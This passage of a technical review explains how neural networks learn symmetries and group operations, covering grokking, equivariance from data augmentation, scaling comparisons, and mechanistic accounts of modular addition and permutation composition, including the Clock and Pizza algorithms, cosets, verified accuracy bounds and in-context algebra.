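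Outside the kernel regime, a network can generalise from fewer cells. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that about p^(5/3) cells are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the network fits them by a wide margin relative to its largest weight. That is about p^(−1/3) of the table, a share that halves when p becomes eight times as large. They also built suitable weights by hand for a closely related version of the task, where gradient descent with a tiny penalty on the largest weight reached similar solutions.

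Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that grokking is a late exit from the kernel regime. In their experiments, the similarity measure hardly changed until the networks had fitted the training data, and then changed a great deal. Starting from much smaller weights made the networks leave the kernel regime earlier and could remove the delay between fitting and generalising.

Their lower bound applies only to squared error, a limitation they acknowledge. A network can have a large squared error and still choose the right answer every time. For example, a network that outputs 0.1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others always chooses correctly, but its squared error is 81% of that of a network that always outputs zeros. It is an open question whether kernel methods need a constant fraction of the table to choose the right answers.

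Even so, the result means a theory of the kernel regime cannot rule out symmetry learning in ordinary networks. Perin and Deny's trained networks are stronger evidence against it, because they were not confined to that regime and still failed. Those experiments used only small networks and a single collection of images. Perin and Deny accept that networks might succeed with other starting weights, richer datasets or more layers. Very small starting weights would be natural to try, because they helped so much with modular addition.

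The two tasks also provide different amounts of evidence. When random cells are missing from an addition table, each symbol still appears with many partners. The digit experiment has thousands of images, but only nine classes from which to infer how a tenth behaves. An experiment with hundreds of classes, half of them shown in every orientation, would be a fairer test of whether networks can learn rotation as a general rule.

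Networks are commonly thought to prefer simple functions. Perin and Deny argue that "simple" in studies of this preference usually means smooth, so that the function changes little between nearby inputs. Rotated copies of a digit can be far apart when compared pixel by pixel, so a preference for smoothness does not link them, even though "rotation never matters" looks like a simple rule.

### Every class in every orientation

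Engineers who know the symmetry in advance can add transformed copies of every training example, which is called data augmentation. This removes the gap in Perin and Deny's data, but does not show what a network does with new kinds of input. Research on that question often concerns equivariance, a generalisation of invariance in which the output transforms along with the input. For example, if a network outlines an apple in a picture, the outline should rotate when the picture does.

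Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved that if infinitely wide networks are trained with full augmentation from many different random starting weights, their average output is exactly equivariant. This holds at every stage of training and for every input, including inputs unlike any in the training set. The individual networks need not be equivariant.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2024) shows that ensembles don't need infinitely wide networks to learn equivariance. The proof resembles the one about unseen letters. Rotating a fully augmented training set gives back the same set. If the starting weights are as likely to take any value as the corresponding "rotated" value, training preserves that balance. A preference for upright images is then as likely as the matching preference for rotated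 ones, so the two cancel when the networks' outputs are averaged.

The guarantee holds only if the architecture does not favour one orientation. A convolutional filter meets this condition for quarter turns if the patch of pixels it covers keeps its shape when rotated, but not otherwise. The guarantee also fails if one class is missing an orientation, because rotating the training set then changes it. So the theorem does not imply that an average of many networks would pass Perin and Deny's test.

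Gerken and Kessel measured how much the averaging matters. In one task, networks predicted the energy of a small grid of magnetic spins, which stays the same when the grid is rotated by 90 degrees. On inputs far from the training data, rotation changed the output of large averages of wide networks by about 0.8% of a typical energy, compared with 82% for individual networks.

They also trained convolutional networks on rotated pictures of clothing and tested them on handwritten digits. None of the clothing labels is correct for a digit, but an invariant network should give a digit the same label in every orientation. The table shows the average number of orientations that received the same label as the unrotated image.

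| Method | Of 4 orientations | Of 8 | Of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 100 networks | 3.85 | 7.72 | 15.24 |
| Single network | 3.41 | 6.73 | 12.77 |
| Network with built-in rotation symmetry | 4.00 | 7.71 | 15.08 |

Rotating a grid of pixels by anything other than quarter turns blurs the image, so the built-in symmetry is imperfect at those angles. *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) shows in theory that, at infinite width, the average of ordinary networks trained with augmentation converges to a network with the symmetry built in.

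The evidence is less favourable for single networks, which are what most people use. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, trained five-layer MLPs on digits in four orientations, leaving out the 9s to avoid confusion with 6s. They compared a network trained with augmentation to one whose first layer had built-in rotation symmetry. They also tried penalising any change in the network's raw scores when the image rotated. They tested whether each network relied on the same parts of a digit in every orientation by mapping the most influential pixels, turning the maps back to a common orientation and calculating their similarity, where 1 means the same pattern.

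| Training method | Accuracy | Similarity of the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in symmetry | 94.6% | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 94.0% | 0.17 |
| Augmentation with penalty | 87.9% | 0.95 |

The network trained with augmentation alone was almost as accurate as the one with built-in symmetry, but it appeared to use different features for each orientation. The similarity of 0.17 may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers kept only pixels with at least 90% of the maximum influence, so a small change in the ranking of the pixels could alter the map considerably. The similarity was higher, at 0.57, for images shifted sideways.

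A second test avoids this problem. Moskalev and colleagues gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothing and measured how much rotation changed the predicted probabilities. The invariance learned from augmentation broke down with even a little blending, while the built-in symmetry and the invariance learned with the penalty remained.

But the penalty also made the network less sensitive to all changes, including those that distinguish one digit from another, which may explain the lower accuracy. A network that ignored its input would satisfy the penalty perfectly, just as the program that always answers 0 is perfectly commutative.

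These findings are compatible with the theorems about averages. Gerken and Kessel's individual networks also lost much of their invariance on unfamiliar inputs. Augmentation can teach a single network the right answer in each orientation without teaching it a rule that applies to all of them.

*On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (2025) compared filters in ordinary convolutional networks before and after training and found that symmetry emerged in between. It was consistently high in networks that classified photographs of objects and scenes, where rotation does not change the label, but it varied with the dataset and the task. Symmetrical filters do not make a whole network invariant, because later layers can treat positions differently.

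### Transformers and three-dimensional shapes

A transformer may learn rotations more easily if its inputs are coordinates instead of pixels. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to classify objects such as chairs, represented as sets of points in space. The transformers had no position vectors, so the order of the points made no difference even before training, but they had to learn rotation invariance from a limited number of augmented copies of each object.

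Shifting, rotating and resizing were the easiest transformations to learn. Combinations of these transformations were harder on a standard set of ten object types. Transformations that change angles, such as stretching an object in one direction, needed far more augmentation and still gave worse results.

The researchers also trained on small transformations and tested on larger ones of the same kind. The transformers remained largely invariant beyond the training range. For rotations and reflections, they were only slightly less accurate than PointNet, a network with a module that can learn to turn objects to a standard orientation. The transformers generalised further than Moskalev and colleagues' MLPs, although the object types had appeared in training and only the size of the transformation was new.

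Attention offers an explanation. Before any normalisation, an attention head scores two points with coordinates xᵢ and xⱼ by calculating

xᵢᵀBxⱼ,

where B is a matrix that depends on the learned weights. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the dot product of the two points. Rotating the whole object leaves all such dot products unchanged, so the head pays the same attention to each point whatever the rotation.

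Santos-Escriche and colleagues proved that a weaker condition is enough. Only the differences between a point's attention scores for the other points have to stay the same, because an attention head converts its scores into proportions. In a transformer trained with 16 rotated copies of each object, attention patterns on held-out objects hardly changed under rotation. This matches the predicted mechanism, but a causal intervention would be needed to show that the classification depends on it.

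The comparison with Perin and Deny's digits shows that how easily a network learns rotation invariance depends heavily on the encoding. When the inputs are coordinates, a rotation applies the same small matrix to every point, and a transformer can become invariant to it by learning one suitable matrix B. An MLP that takes pixels as input has no equally easy solution. But Santos-Escriche and colleagues gave every object type the same kinds of augmentation, so their experiments do not show whether a transformer would extend rotation invariance to a type that appeared in only one orientation during training.

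### Whether scale makes built-in symmetry unnecessary

Many researchers expect networks to learn symmetries for themselves, given enough data and computation, and some prominent systems have moved in this direction. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, had built-in equivariance, but its successor AlphaFold 3 relies on augmentation instead.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared built-in equivariance with data augmentation in transformers that predict how rigid objects interact. The equivariant transformers needed less data. Ordinary transformers trained with augmentation could close this gap given enough passes through the data, but the equivariant transformers did better at every compute budget tested.

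Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage grows with scale. Their networks predicted the energy of a molecule, which does not change when the molecule rotates, and the forces on its atoms, which rotate with it. The training set contained 34 million examples. For each architecture, the error L fell roughly as a power of the computation C:

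L ≈ F · C^(−γ).

A better constant F gives an architecture the same proportional advantage at every scale, while a larger exponent γ gives it an advantage that grows with scale. If γ is 0.2, a thousandfold increase in computation divides the error by about 4, and if γ is 0.3, by about 8. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found larger exponents for the architectures with built-in symmetry, and the largest for the one that represents directions in space in the most detail.

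Adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry did not seem to help as much as building it in. Averaging an ordinary network's predictions over several rotations at test time improved F but not γ.

The gap between the architectures widened over the range of scales that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested. It should eventually have narrowed if ordinary networks discovered the symmetry once they were large enough. The range was limited because each model had to fit in a single graphics processor's memory. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also left out ordinary transformers, which became unstable when scaled up on this task, so their results do not show how a much larger transformer would perform.

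## Inside networks that have learned modular addition and other group operations

Researchers have traced much of the calculation from input to output in small networks trained on group operations. This helps explain how the networks reach their answers, which held-out accuracy alone does not show.

### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The network read "a b =" and gave its answer at the "=" sign. Its attention heads fed a layer of 512 neurons. It was trained on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, so each number appeared about 34 times in each position. It soon fitted these pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through them its accuracy on the other 70% rose to nearly 100%.

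By studying the weights and the internal activity, Nanda and colleagues identified three steps:

1. The embedding turns each number a into an angle wa, which it represents by cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is called the frequency. The numbers 0 to 112 then lie around a circle.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine the two angles using the identities
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and
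   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The last layer gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

For example, in 3 + 4 modulo 5 with k = 1, each number is 72° further round the circle than the one before, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°.

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 4 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

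The identities give

cos(w(a+b)) = (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81,

sin(w(a+b)) = (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59.

These are the cosine and sine of 144°, the position of 2. The scores for the answers 0 to 4 are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81, so the answer is 2.

Modulo 113, a single frequency would barely separate the correct answer, which scores 1, from the best wrong answer, which scores cos(2π/113), or 0.998. The network added the scores from five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores worse at others. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

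### Testing the account by intervention

Waves in a network's activity do not prove that the network uses them. Nanda and colleagues therefore changed the activity and measured the effect on the loss:

- They removed one frequency at a time from the output scores. Removing any of the five raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%.
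- They replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using a single frequency. Accuracy did not change.
- They kept only the parts of the neurons' activity that matched cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at the five frequencies. The loss fell by 77%.
- The last layer reads the neurons' activity along ten main directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only these halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability (4.73).

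The network also worked better without the parts that the account leaves out, which suggests that those parts were mostly noise.

Nanda and colleagues then measured the five frequencies at earlier points in training. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000 passes, the angle mechanism gradually replaced memorisation on the training examples, while the loss on held-out pairs barely changed. That loss fell only when weight decay removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of measurement most completely.

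The same sequence may explain why Tan and Huang's network did not obey the commutative law until it grokked. A symmetric mechanism could have been forming well before then, while memorised answers still interfered.

### Why the order drops out

Swapping a and b does not change cos(wa)cos(wb) or sin(wa)sin(wb), and it only reverses the order of the two terms added in the sine identity. The values of cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) therefore stay the same, and every later step uses only these values. Commutativity follows from the algorithm, as it does for the adder in the earlier table of simple programs, without any step that sorts the inputs or compares (a,b) with (b,a).

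A trained network only approximates the trigonometric identities, and only some errors would make the order of the inputs matter. At frequency 14, Nanda and colleagues measured coefficients of 44.6 for cos(wa)cos(wb) and 43.6 for sin(wa)sin(wb). This mismatch makes the sum slightly inaccurate, but the sum is still commutative because swapping a and b leaves each product unchanged. In the sine identity, unequal coefficients for sin(wa)cos(wb) and cos(wa)sin(wb) would give different results for (a,b) and (b,a), but those coefficients agree to three digits at all five frequencies. The identities explain between 93% and 98% of the variance in these signals, and the rest could still depend on order.

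Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, found an even simpler reason for commutativity in a two-layer transformer that adds modulo 59. The network uses the same weights to calculate a vector for each number. Its final layer of neurons receives almost exactly the sum of the two vectors, and that sum is the same in either order. When the researchers ran this part by itself on all pairs of numbers, it got 99.94% right. The architecture supplied the shared weights, but the network had to learn to attend to both numbers about equally.

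This kind of commutativity holds only for numbers whose embeddings training has placed on the circles. If a number never appears as an input, the prediction error never corrects its embedding. With Nanda and colleagues' settings, weight decay would multiply that embedding by 0.999 at every step, leaving about 0.005% of its original length after 10,000 steps. Its cosine and sine signals would be practically zero, as would every product that contains them, so the mechanism could not add the number to anything. This fits the weak consistency that Kvinge and colleagues found on an unseen element.

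### The Clock and the Pizza

The identities in step 2 involve multiplying a signal from a by a signal from b. Attention can do this because its weights depend on the inputs and multiply the vectors passing through. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with uniform attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight, so it cannot multiply the signals this way. They call Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock and the one they found with uniform attention the Pizza.

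The Pizza also starts by placing the numbers on a circle, but then it takes the midpoint of the two points. Modulo 5, the pairs that add up to 2 give these midpoints:

| Pair | Angles | Angle of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 72°, 72° | 72° | 1 |
| 0 and 2 | 0°, 144° | 72° | 0.31 |
| 3 and 4 | 216°, 288° | 252° | 0.81 |

Since 252° is exactly opposite 72°, all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, and these lines divide the disc like the cuts in a pizza. To find the sum, the network in effect doubles the midpoint's angle. Twice 72° is 144°, the position of 2, and twice 252° is 504°, which is also 144° after subtracting a full turn.

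Doubling an angle t does not require multiplying two signals, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and a network can build absolute values from ReLU units. The Pizza's score for an answer c is approximately

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The extra factor doesn't depend on the order of a and b, but it is small when they are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. Using several circles solves this problem, since numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. A Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right using only one of its circles, and 100% using six.

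Uniform attention averages the embeddings of the two numbers, E_a and E_b, into the vector (E_a + E_b)/2. This average is the same in either order, so commutativity comes largely from the architecture, as in the toy model that adds its embeddings.

### What gradient symmetricity measures

To tell the two algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues calculated how the score Q for an answer c would change if E_a changed slightly, and did the same for E_b. Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between these two gradients over a sample of triples (a,b,c):

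s = average of sim(∂Q/∂E_a, ∂Q/∂E_b).

It was 99.37% in their example with uniform attention and 33.36% in the one with ordinary attention.

Gradient symmetricity compares the gradients for the two different numbers in the same input. Commutativity requires something else, that the gradient for a number in first place equal the gradient for that number in second place after the swap. A commutative network can therefore have a low gradient symmetricity. For example, a Clock with a single circle is exactly commutative, but its similarity is cos(w(a−b)), which averages zero over all pairs. A high value suggests that the network responds to the two embeddings in the same way, as it would if it used only their sum.

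Zhong and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share.

Many networks fitted neither description. Among the transformers that added perfectly, only 34% of those with one layer had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles, compared with between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks used for later study.

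### One algorithm or several

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm. They trained hundreds of networks on addition modulo 59 and examined all the neurons with the same frequency together. Before the ReLU, a typical neuron in the first layer after the inputs combine has the value

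cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where training sets the shifts φ and ψ. In transformers with either kind of attention, φ and ψ are usually close to equal. Each neuron then treats a and b alike, and together the neurons represent a pair by the sum of its two points on the circle, as in the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found this even in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

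Their own measurements support the weaker conclusion that the two kinds of network have much in common but are not identical. Gradient symmetricity could not classify every network correctly, but its distribution differed greatly between the two kinds of attention. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also contained a wave in a+b before the ReLU, so attention had already done some multiplication.

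When an MLP instead receives the two embeddings concatenated, φ and ψ are largely unrelated. A single neuron then generally responds differently to (a,b) and (b,a), but the whole network can still add. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if the shifts are random and independent, and each neuron's output weight for the answer c is cos(wc + φ + ψ), the probability that the network answers a+b approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

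The formula for the output weights also shows how commutativity arises. Swapping a and b has the same effect on a neuron as swapping φ and ψ, and the output weight depends only on φ + ψ. A large random collection contains about as many neurons with shifts near (ψ,φ) as near (φ,ψ). The differences between the two orders therefore cancel, and the network can be almost exactly commutative even if hardly any of its neurons are.

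### Remainders and approximate cosets

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a more general description that covers all these variants. It starts from the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine any whole number below 91, so a sum in that range with remainders 3 and 10 must be 10. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, so this method finds the answer by intersecting cosets.

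A neuron can detect cosets if its frequency shares a factor with the modulus. Modulo 66, a wave with frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it has the same value for all numbers with the same remainder after division by 6. These numbers form a coset. Since 67 is prime, addition modulo 67 has no such cosets, but a wave with frequency 11 still has similar values for numbers six apart. McCracken and colleagues call sets of such numbers approximate cosets. Each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset, and several frequencies together identify the answer.

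They also calculated how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose that it uses m frequencies chosen at random and adds their scores with equal weight. The correct answer then beats every other answer by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.95, six frequencies are enough, close to the five in Nanda and colleagues' network. For n = 10,000, ten are enough.

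In the experiments, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus n, except in MLPs with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs, which used about n/2 frequencies. Adding a learned embedding or a second hidden layer reduced the number sharply, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. Modulo 66, networks preferred frequencies that produce exact cosets.

The description is too general to distinguish between the ways in which networks combine waves of a single frequency. A wave is positive for about half of all numbers, so an approximate coset can contain half the table's symbols, whereas the exact cosets in the modulo-66 example contain 11 each. The description therefore fits many networks built from such waves.

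### Work of 2026 on how the waves arise

According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), each neuron settles on a single frequency, which its random starting weights determine. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that neurons also settle on a single frequency for other commutative groups, such as pairs of numbers added modulo 3 and modulo 5. In that study, the networks were trained on every possible combination of inputs, so the result describes what they represent but doesn't test whether they generalise.

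The mechanism also appears in a network that receives images instead of symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines a model that receives pictures of two numbers, a and b, and generates a picture of their sum. The model's attention layer contains separate waves for a and b, and the next layer contains the products that the identities require.

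The Fourier fraction, a measure from *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), is the share of the variation in a network's hidden activity that depends only on a+b. It could help to distinguish a network that adds from one that only ignores order. The sorter described earlier would have the same activity for 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 but different activity for 5 + 2, so much of the variation would be symmetric without depending only on the sum. Modulo 113, the space of all symmetric functions has 6,440 dimensions after subtracting averages, and the functions that depend only on the sum account for 112 of them. A Pizza network would also score below 100%, because its extra factor depends on a−b.

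### Operations in which order matters

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups. Two were modular addition, and the other five were non-commutative: the symmetries of polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the permutations of five and of six objects, and the even permutations of five objects. The MLPs had separate embeddings for the left and right inputs, while the transformers used one embedding for both and had to rely on position to distinguish them. Both kinds of network learned all seven groups, with low average loss on the test data. Commutativity is therefore not built into their design, so their success on addition can be evidence of what they learn.

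The 120 permutations of five objects form 14,400 ordered pairs, and only 840 of these give the same result when composed in either order. For any other pair, a network that ignored order would give the same answer both ways and be right at most once, so its overall accuracy could not exceed 53%. This limit applies to any network that passes on only the sum of the two input embeddings, however long it trains. An ordinary transformer can treat the two orders differently, so when it becomes commutative on an addition table, the data must have contributed.

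Chughtai and colleagues explain these networks with representation theory. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches the group operation: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). In their account, the embeddings contain ρ(a) and ρ(b), the neurons multiply them, and the last layer scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹.

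For modular addition, ρ(a) is the matrix that rotates the plane by the angle wa. Multiplying two such matrices gives the identities in step 2, and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so Nanda and colleagues' algorithm is a special case. Rotations of the plane commute, so the order of multiplication does not affect the result, but the matrices for most permutations do not commute.

For permutations, the matrices can be ones that rearrange the entries of a vector. The trace then counts the objects that ab and c send to the same place. With five objects, the correct answer scores 5 and any other scores at most 3, because two permutations that agree on four objects must agree on the fifth. The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely mainly used a four-dimensional version of this representation, in which every score is lower by 1.

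The network also used the sign, which is +1 for a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. It learned the sign after about 250 passes through the data and the main representation only after about 50,000. Since ab and ba always have the same sign, the part it learned first was commutative even though the full operation was not.

Interventions by Chughtai and colleagues supported this account. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the main representation of ab raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Removing the parts that matched a or b alone made no difference. However, only 11% of the variance in the main group of neurons matched ab, and 12% was unexplained.

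### Matrices or cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same architecture on the permutations of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. They found that the signals reaching a neuron from the left and right inputs took only a few distinct values, each corresponding to a coset. One coset, for example, might contain every permutation that moves the object in place 5 to place 1.

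One of their examples works as follows. The first permutation moves the object in place 5 to some place i, and the second permutation moves the object in some place j to place 1. Each input contributes a number to the neuron:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the first permutation, if i is this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Contribution of the second permutation, if j is this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

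The two numbers add up to zero only when i = j, in which case the object that began in place 5 ends in place 1. After the ReLU, one neuron outputs zero whether the total is zero or negative, but a second neuron with the signs reversed gives a positive output when the total is negative. The 25 combinations of a starting place and a final place together identify the permutation, and no step multiplies matrices.

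Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that explains both observations. The representation matrices in these networks move a small set of vectors onto one another. For permutations of four objects, the vectors can point to the corners of a tetrahedron, and every matrix rotates or reflects it onto itself. For five objects, there are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

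Let b and b′ be two vectors from this set, let a be a fixed vector, and let x and y be the inputs. Up to scaling, the neuron for b and b′ has the activity

ReLU[bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′],

and its effect on the score for an answer z is −bᵀρ(z)b′ multiplied by that activity.

The left signal, bᵀρ(x)a, contains a representation matrix, which is the part of the mechanism that Chughtai and colleagues reported. Its value depends only on which of five vectors ρ(x) moves onto b, so it has only five possible values. All the permutations that give the same value form a coset, which is the part that Stander and colleagues reported.

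The formula also shows how the network selects the answer. If xy moves b′ onto b, the two signals are equal and the neuron is inactive. Otherwise the neuron may be active, and if so it lowers the scores of the answers that do move b′ onto b. The correct answer's score is not lowered in this way because the neurons that would lower it are inactive.

The idealised score depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ and y⁻¹ are the inverses of the inputs. In a commutative group, written as addition, this is z − x − y, which stays the same when x and y are swapped. In a non-commutative group, swapping them generally changes it, so the same form of calculation accounts for input order in both kinds of group.

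### Proofs of accuracy over every input

Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues gave different explanations, each supported by detailed evidence. A stricter test is to turn an explanation into a proof about the network's accuracy. Gross and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using networks that pick the largest of four numbers. Wu and colleagues applied it to networks trained on group operations.

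A verifier is a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation of how they work, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy over all inputs. The bound must be valid even if the explanation is wrong. A program that always returns 0 meets this condition but is useless. Running the network on every pair gives the exact accuracy without an explanation, but takes the most computation. A good explanation should let the verifier compute a bound close to the true accuracy with less computation.

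Wu and colleagues' verifier works in three steps:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. It calculates the margin, which is the amount by which the correct answer beats every other answer in the idealised network.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If this limit is too small to overturn the margin for a pair of inputs, the real network must answer that pair correctly.

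Symmetry reduces the computation needed in the second step. The idealised score depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so the margin is the same for every input pair. For permutations of five objects, 120 scores are enough to determine the margin, whereas running the network on all 14,400 pairs produces about 1.7 million scores.

On this group, the verifier ran three times faster than checking every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not obtain any useful bound from the earlier explanations alone, because these left out part of the structure and a verifier would have to assume the worst case for that part.

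A network with a weak bound may still prove perfectly accurate when run on every pair. In that case, the explanation, together with the method of bounding errors, does not account for the network's accuracy. Either the explanation misses something in the network, or the verifier's limit on the difference is too pessimistic. The headline result does not distinguish between these possibilities for the 55% of networks without a 95% guarantee.

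Checking all 14,400 pairs is enough to find the network's accuracy, so the proof mainly serves to test the explanation. Such a proof would be more useful for tables too large to check in full. Wu and colleagues report that Yip and colleagues (2024) obtained bounds for modular addition in time proportional to the network's size. Yip and colleagues' explanation treats the sum over many neurons with different shifts as an approximation to an integral.

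A lower bound on a network's accuracy also limits how often it can violate commutativity. If the network gets at least 95% of a large addition table right, at most about 10% of mirrored pairs (a + b and b + a) can contain an error, and only those pairs can violate commutativity. Unlike the estimates from random testing, this limit does not depend on how a researcher samples the pairs.

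## Rules applied to symbols defined in context

A network that adds numbers as angles on a circle can store each number's position in its embedding, because the symbol "3" always means 3. If symbols change meaning from one sequence to the next, as letters do in school algebra, an embedding cannot store a fixed position for each one, so the network has to work out what each symbol means from the rest of the sequence.

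Huang (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, gave a language model ordinary text with each symbol represented by a random vector, which stayed the same within a sequence and changed in the next. Given enough context, the model predicted text about as well as a standard language model. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Algebra*, used symbols with changing meanings in group operations and traced how a transformer finds the answers.

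### The task

Each training sequence is a list of 200 products, or facts, such as "kp=b". To make one, the researchers chose one or more groups with at most 16 elements in total, gave each element a different letter from a set of 16, and drew random products. Some groups were cyclic, which work like addition modulo n. Others were dihedral, made up of the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon, where the order in which two elements are multiplied can change the result. A letter that stands for the identity in one sequence may stand for a quarter turn in the next.

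In the main test, neither the product being asked about nor its mirrored version appears earlier in the sequence. A transformer with four layers and eight attention heads per layer answered up to 99.4% of these questions correctly. It needed more facts for larger groups, for example about 200 for the symmetries of a pentagon, compared with 75 to 100 for smaller dihedral groups. All 16 letters appear in training, so the theorem about unseen symbols does not apply.

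The model did about as well on three groups of eight elements that were missing from training as on the eight-element groups it had seen. Todd and colleagues also tried three structures that lack some of the properties of a group:

- A semigroup is associative but need not have an identity or inverses. With enough facts, accuracy was nearly perfect.
- In a quasigroup, every row and column of the table contains each element once, but the operation need not be associative. Accuracy never passed 50%.
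- A magma can have any table at all. Accuracy was close to zero.

No learner could do well on a magma, just as none could on Chang and colleagues' random tables. The quasigroup result is more informative. When the facts left only one possible answer, the model did as well on quasigroups as on groups, reaching 100% with about 50 facts. The method that carried over to quasigroups depends on one property of the table.

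### Five ways to find a product

Suppose in one sequence the letters d, k, p, b and m stand for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 under addition modulo 5. A reader who does not know this can still answer some questions.

| Strategy | Facts in the sequence | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | kp=b | kp | b |
| Copying from the mirrored fact | kp=b | pk | b |
| Recognising the identity | bd=b | dm | m |
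| Closure and cancellation | bb=k, bp=d, bk=m, mm=b | bm | p |
| Associativity | kk=p, bk=m, mk=d | bp | d |

The fourth strategy is the Sudoku method used to fill in the 25-cell table. Closure means that combining two elements of a group always gives an element of the same group, so the answer must be one of the five letters. Cancellation means that no answer can occur twice in a row or column of the table, so the first three facts rule out k, d and m, and the last rules out b. The fifth strategy regroups the product: bp = b(kk) = (bk)k = mk = d.

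Todd and colleagues calculated that these strategies could answer 84.7% of held-out questions, averaged across sequence lengths. The model's accuracy was within two or three percentage points of that figure. They also built a separate test set for each strategy.

| Strategy | Accuracy with 5 facts | With 50 | With 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copying from the mirrored fact | 92% | 98% | 99% |
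| Recognising the identity | 94% | 99% | 98% |
| Closure and cancellation | 57% | 97% | 76% |
| Associativity | 65% | 60% | 40% |

Accuracy on associativity never exceeded 66%. In other training runs with sufficiently large models, it ranged from 52% to 88%, although overall accuracy was above 93% in all of them. A model can therefore do very well on this task without reliably using associativity, one of the defining properties of a group.

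The fall in the fourth row may reflect a lack of practice, because late in a training sequence the model can nearly always copy the answer from an earlier fact. Two groups of eight elements each have 128 possible products between them. If the sequence draws these evenly, the chance that neither order of a given pair has appeared among 199 earlier facts is about 4%.

### One head that copies

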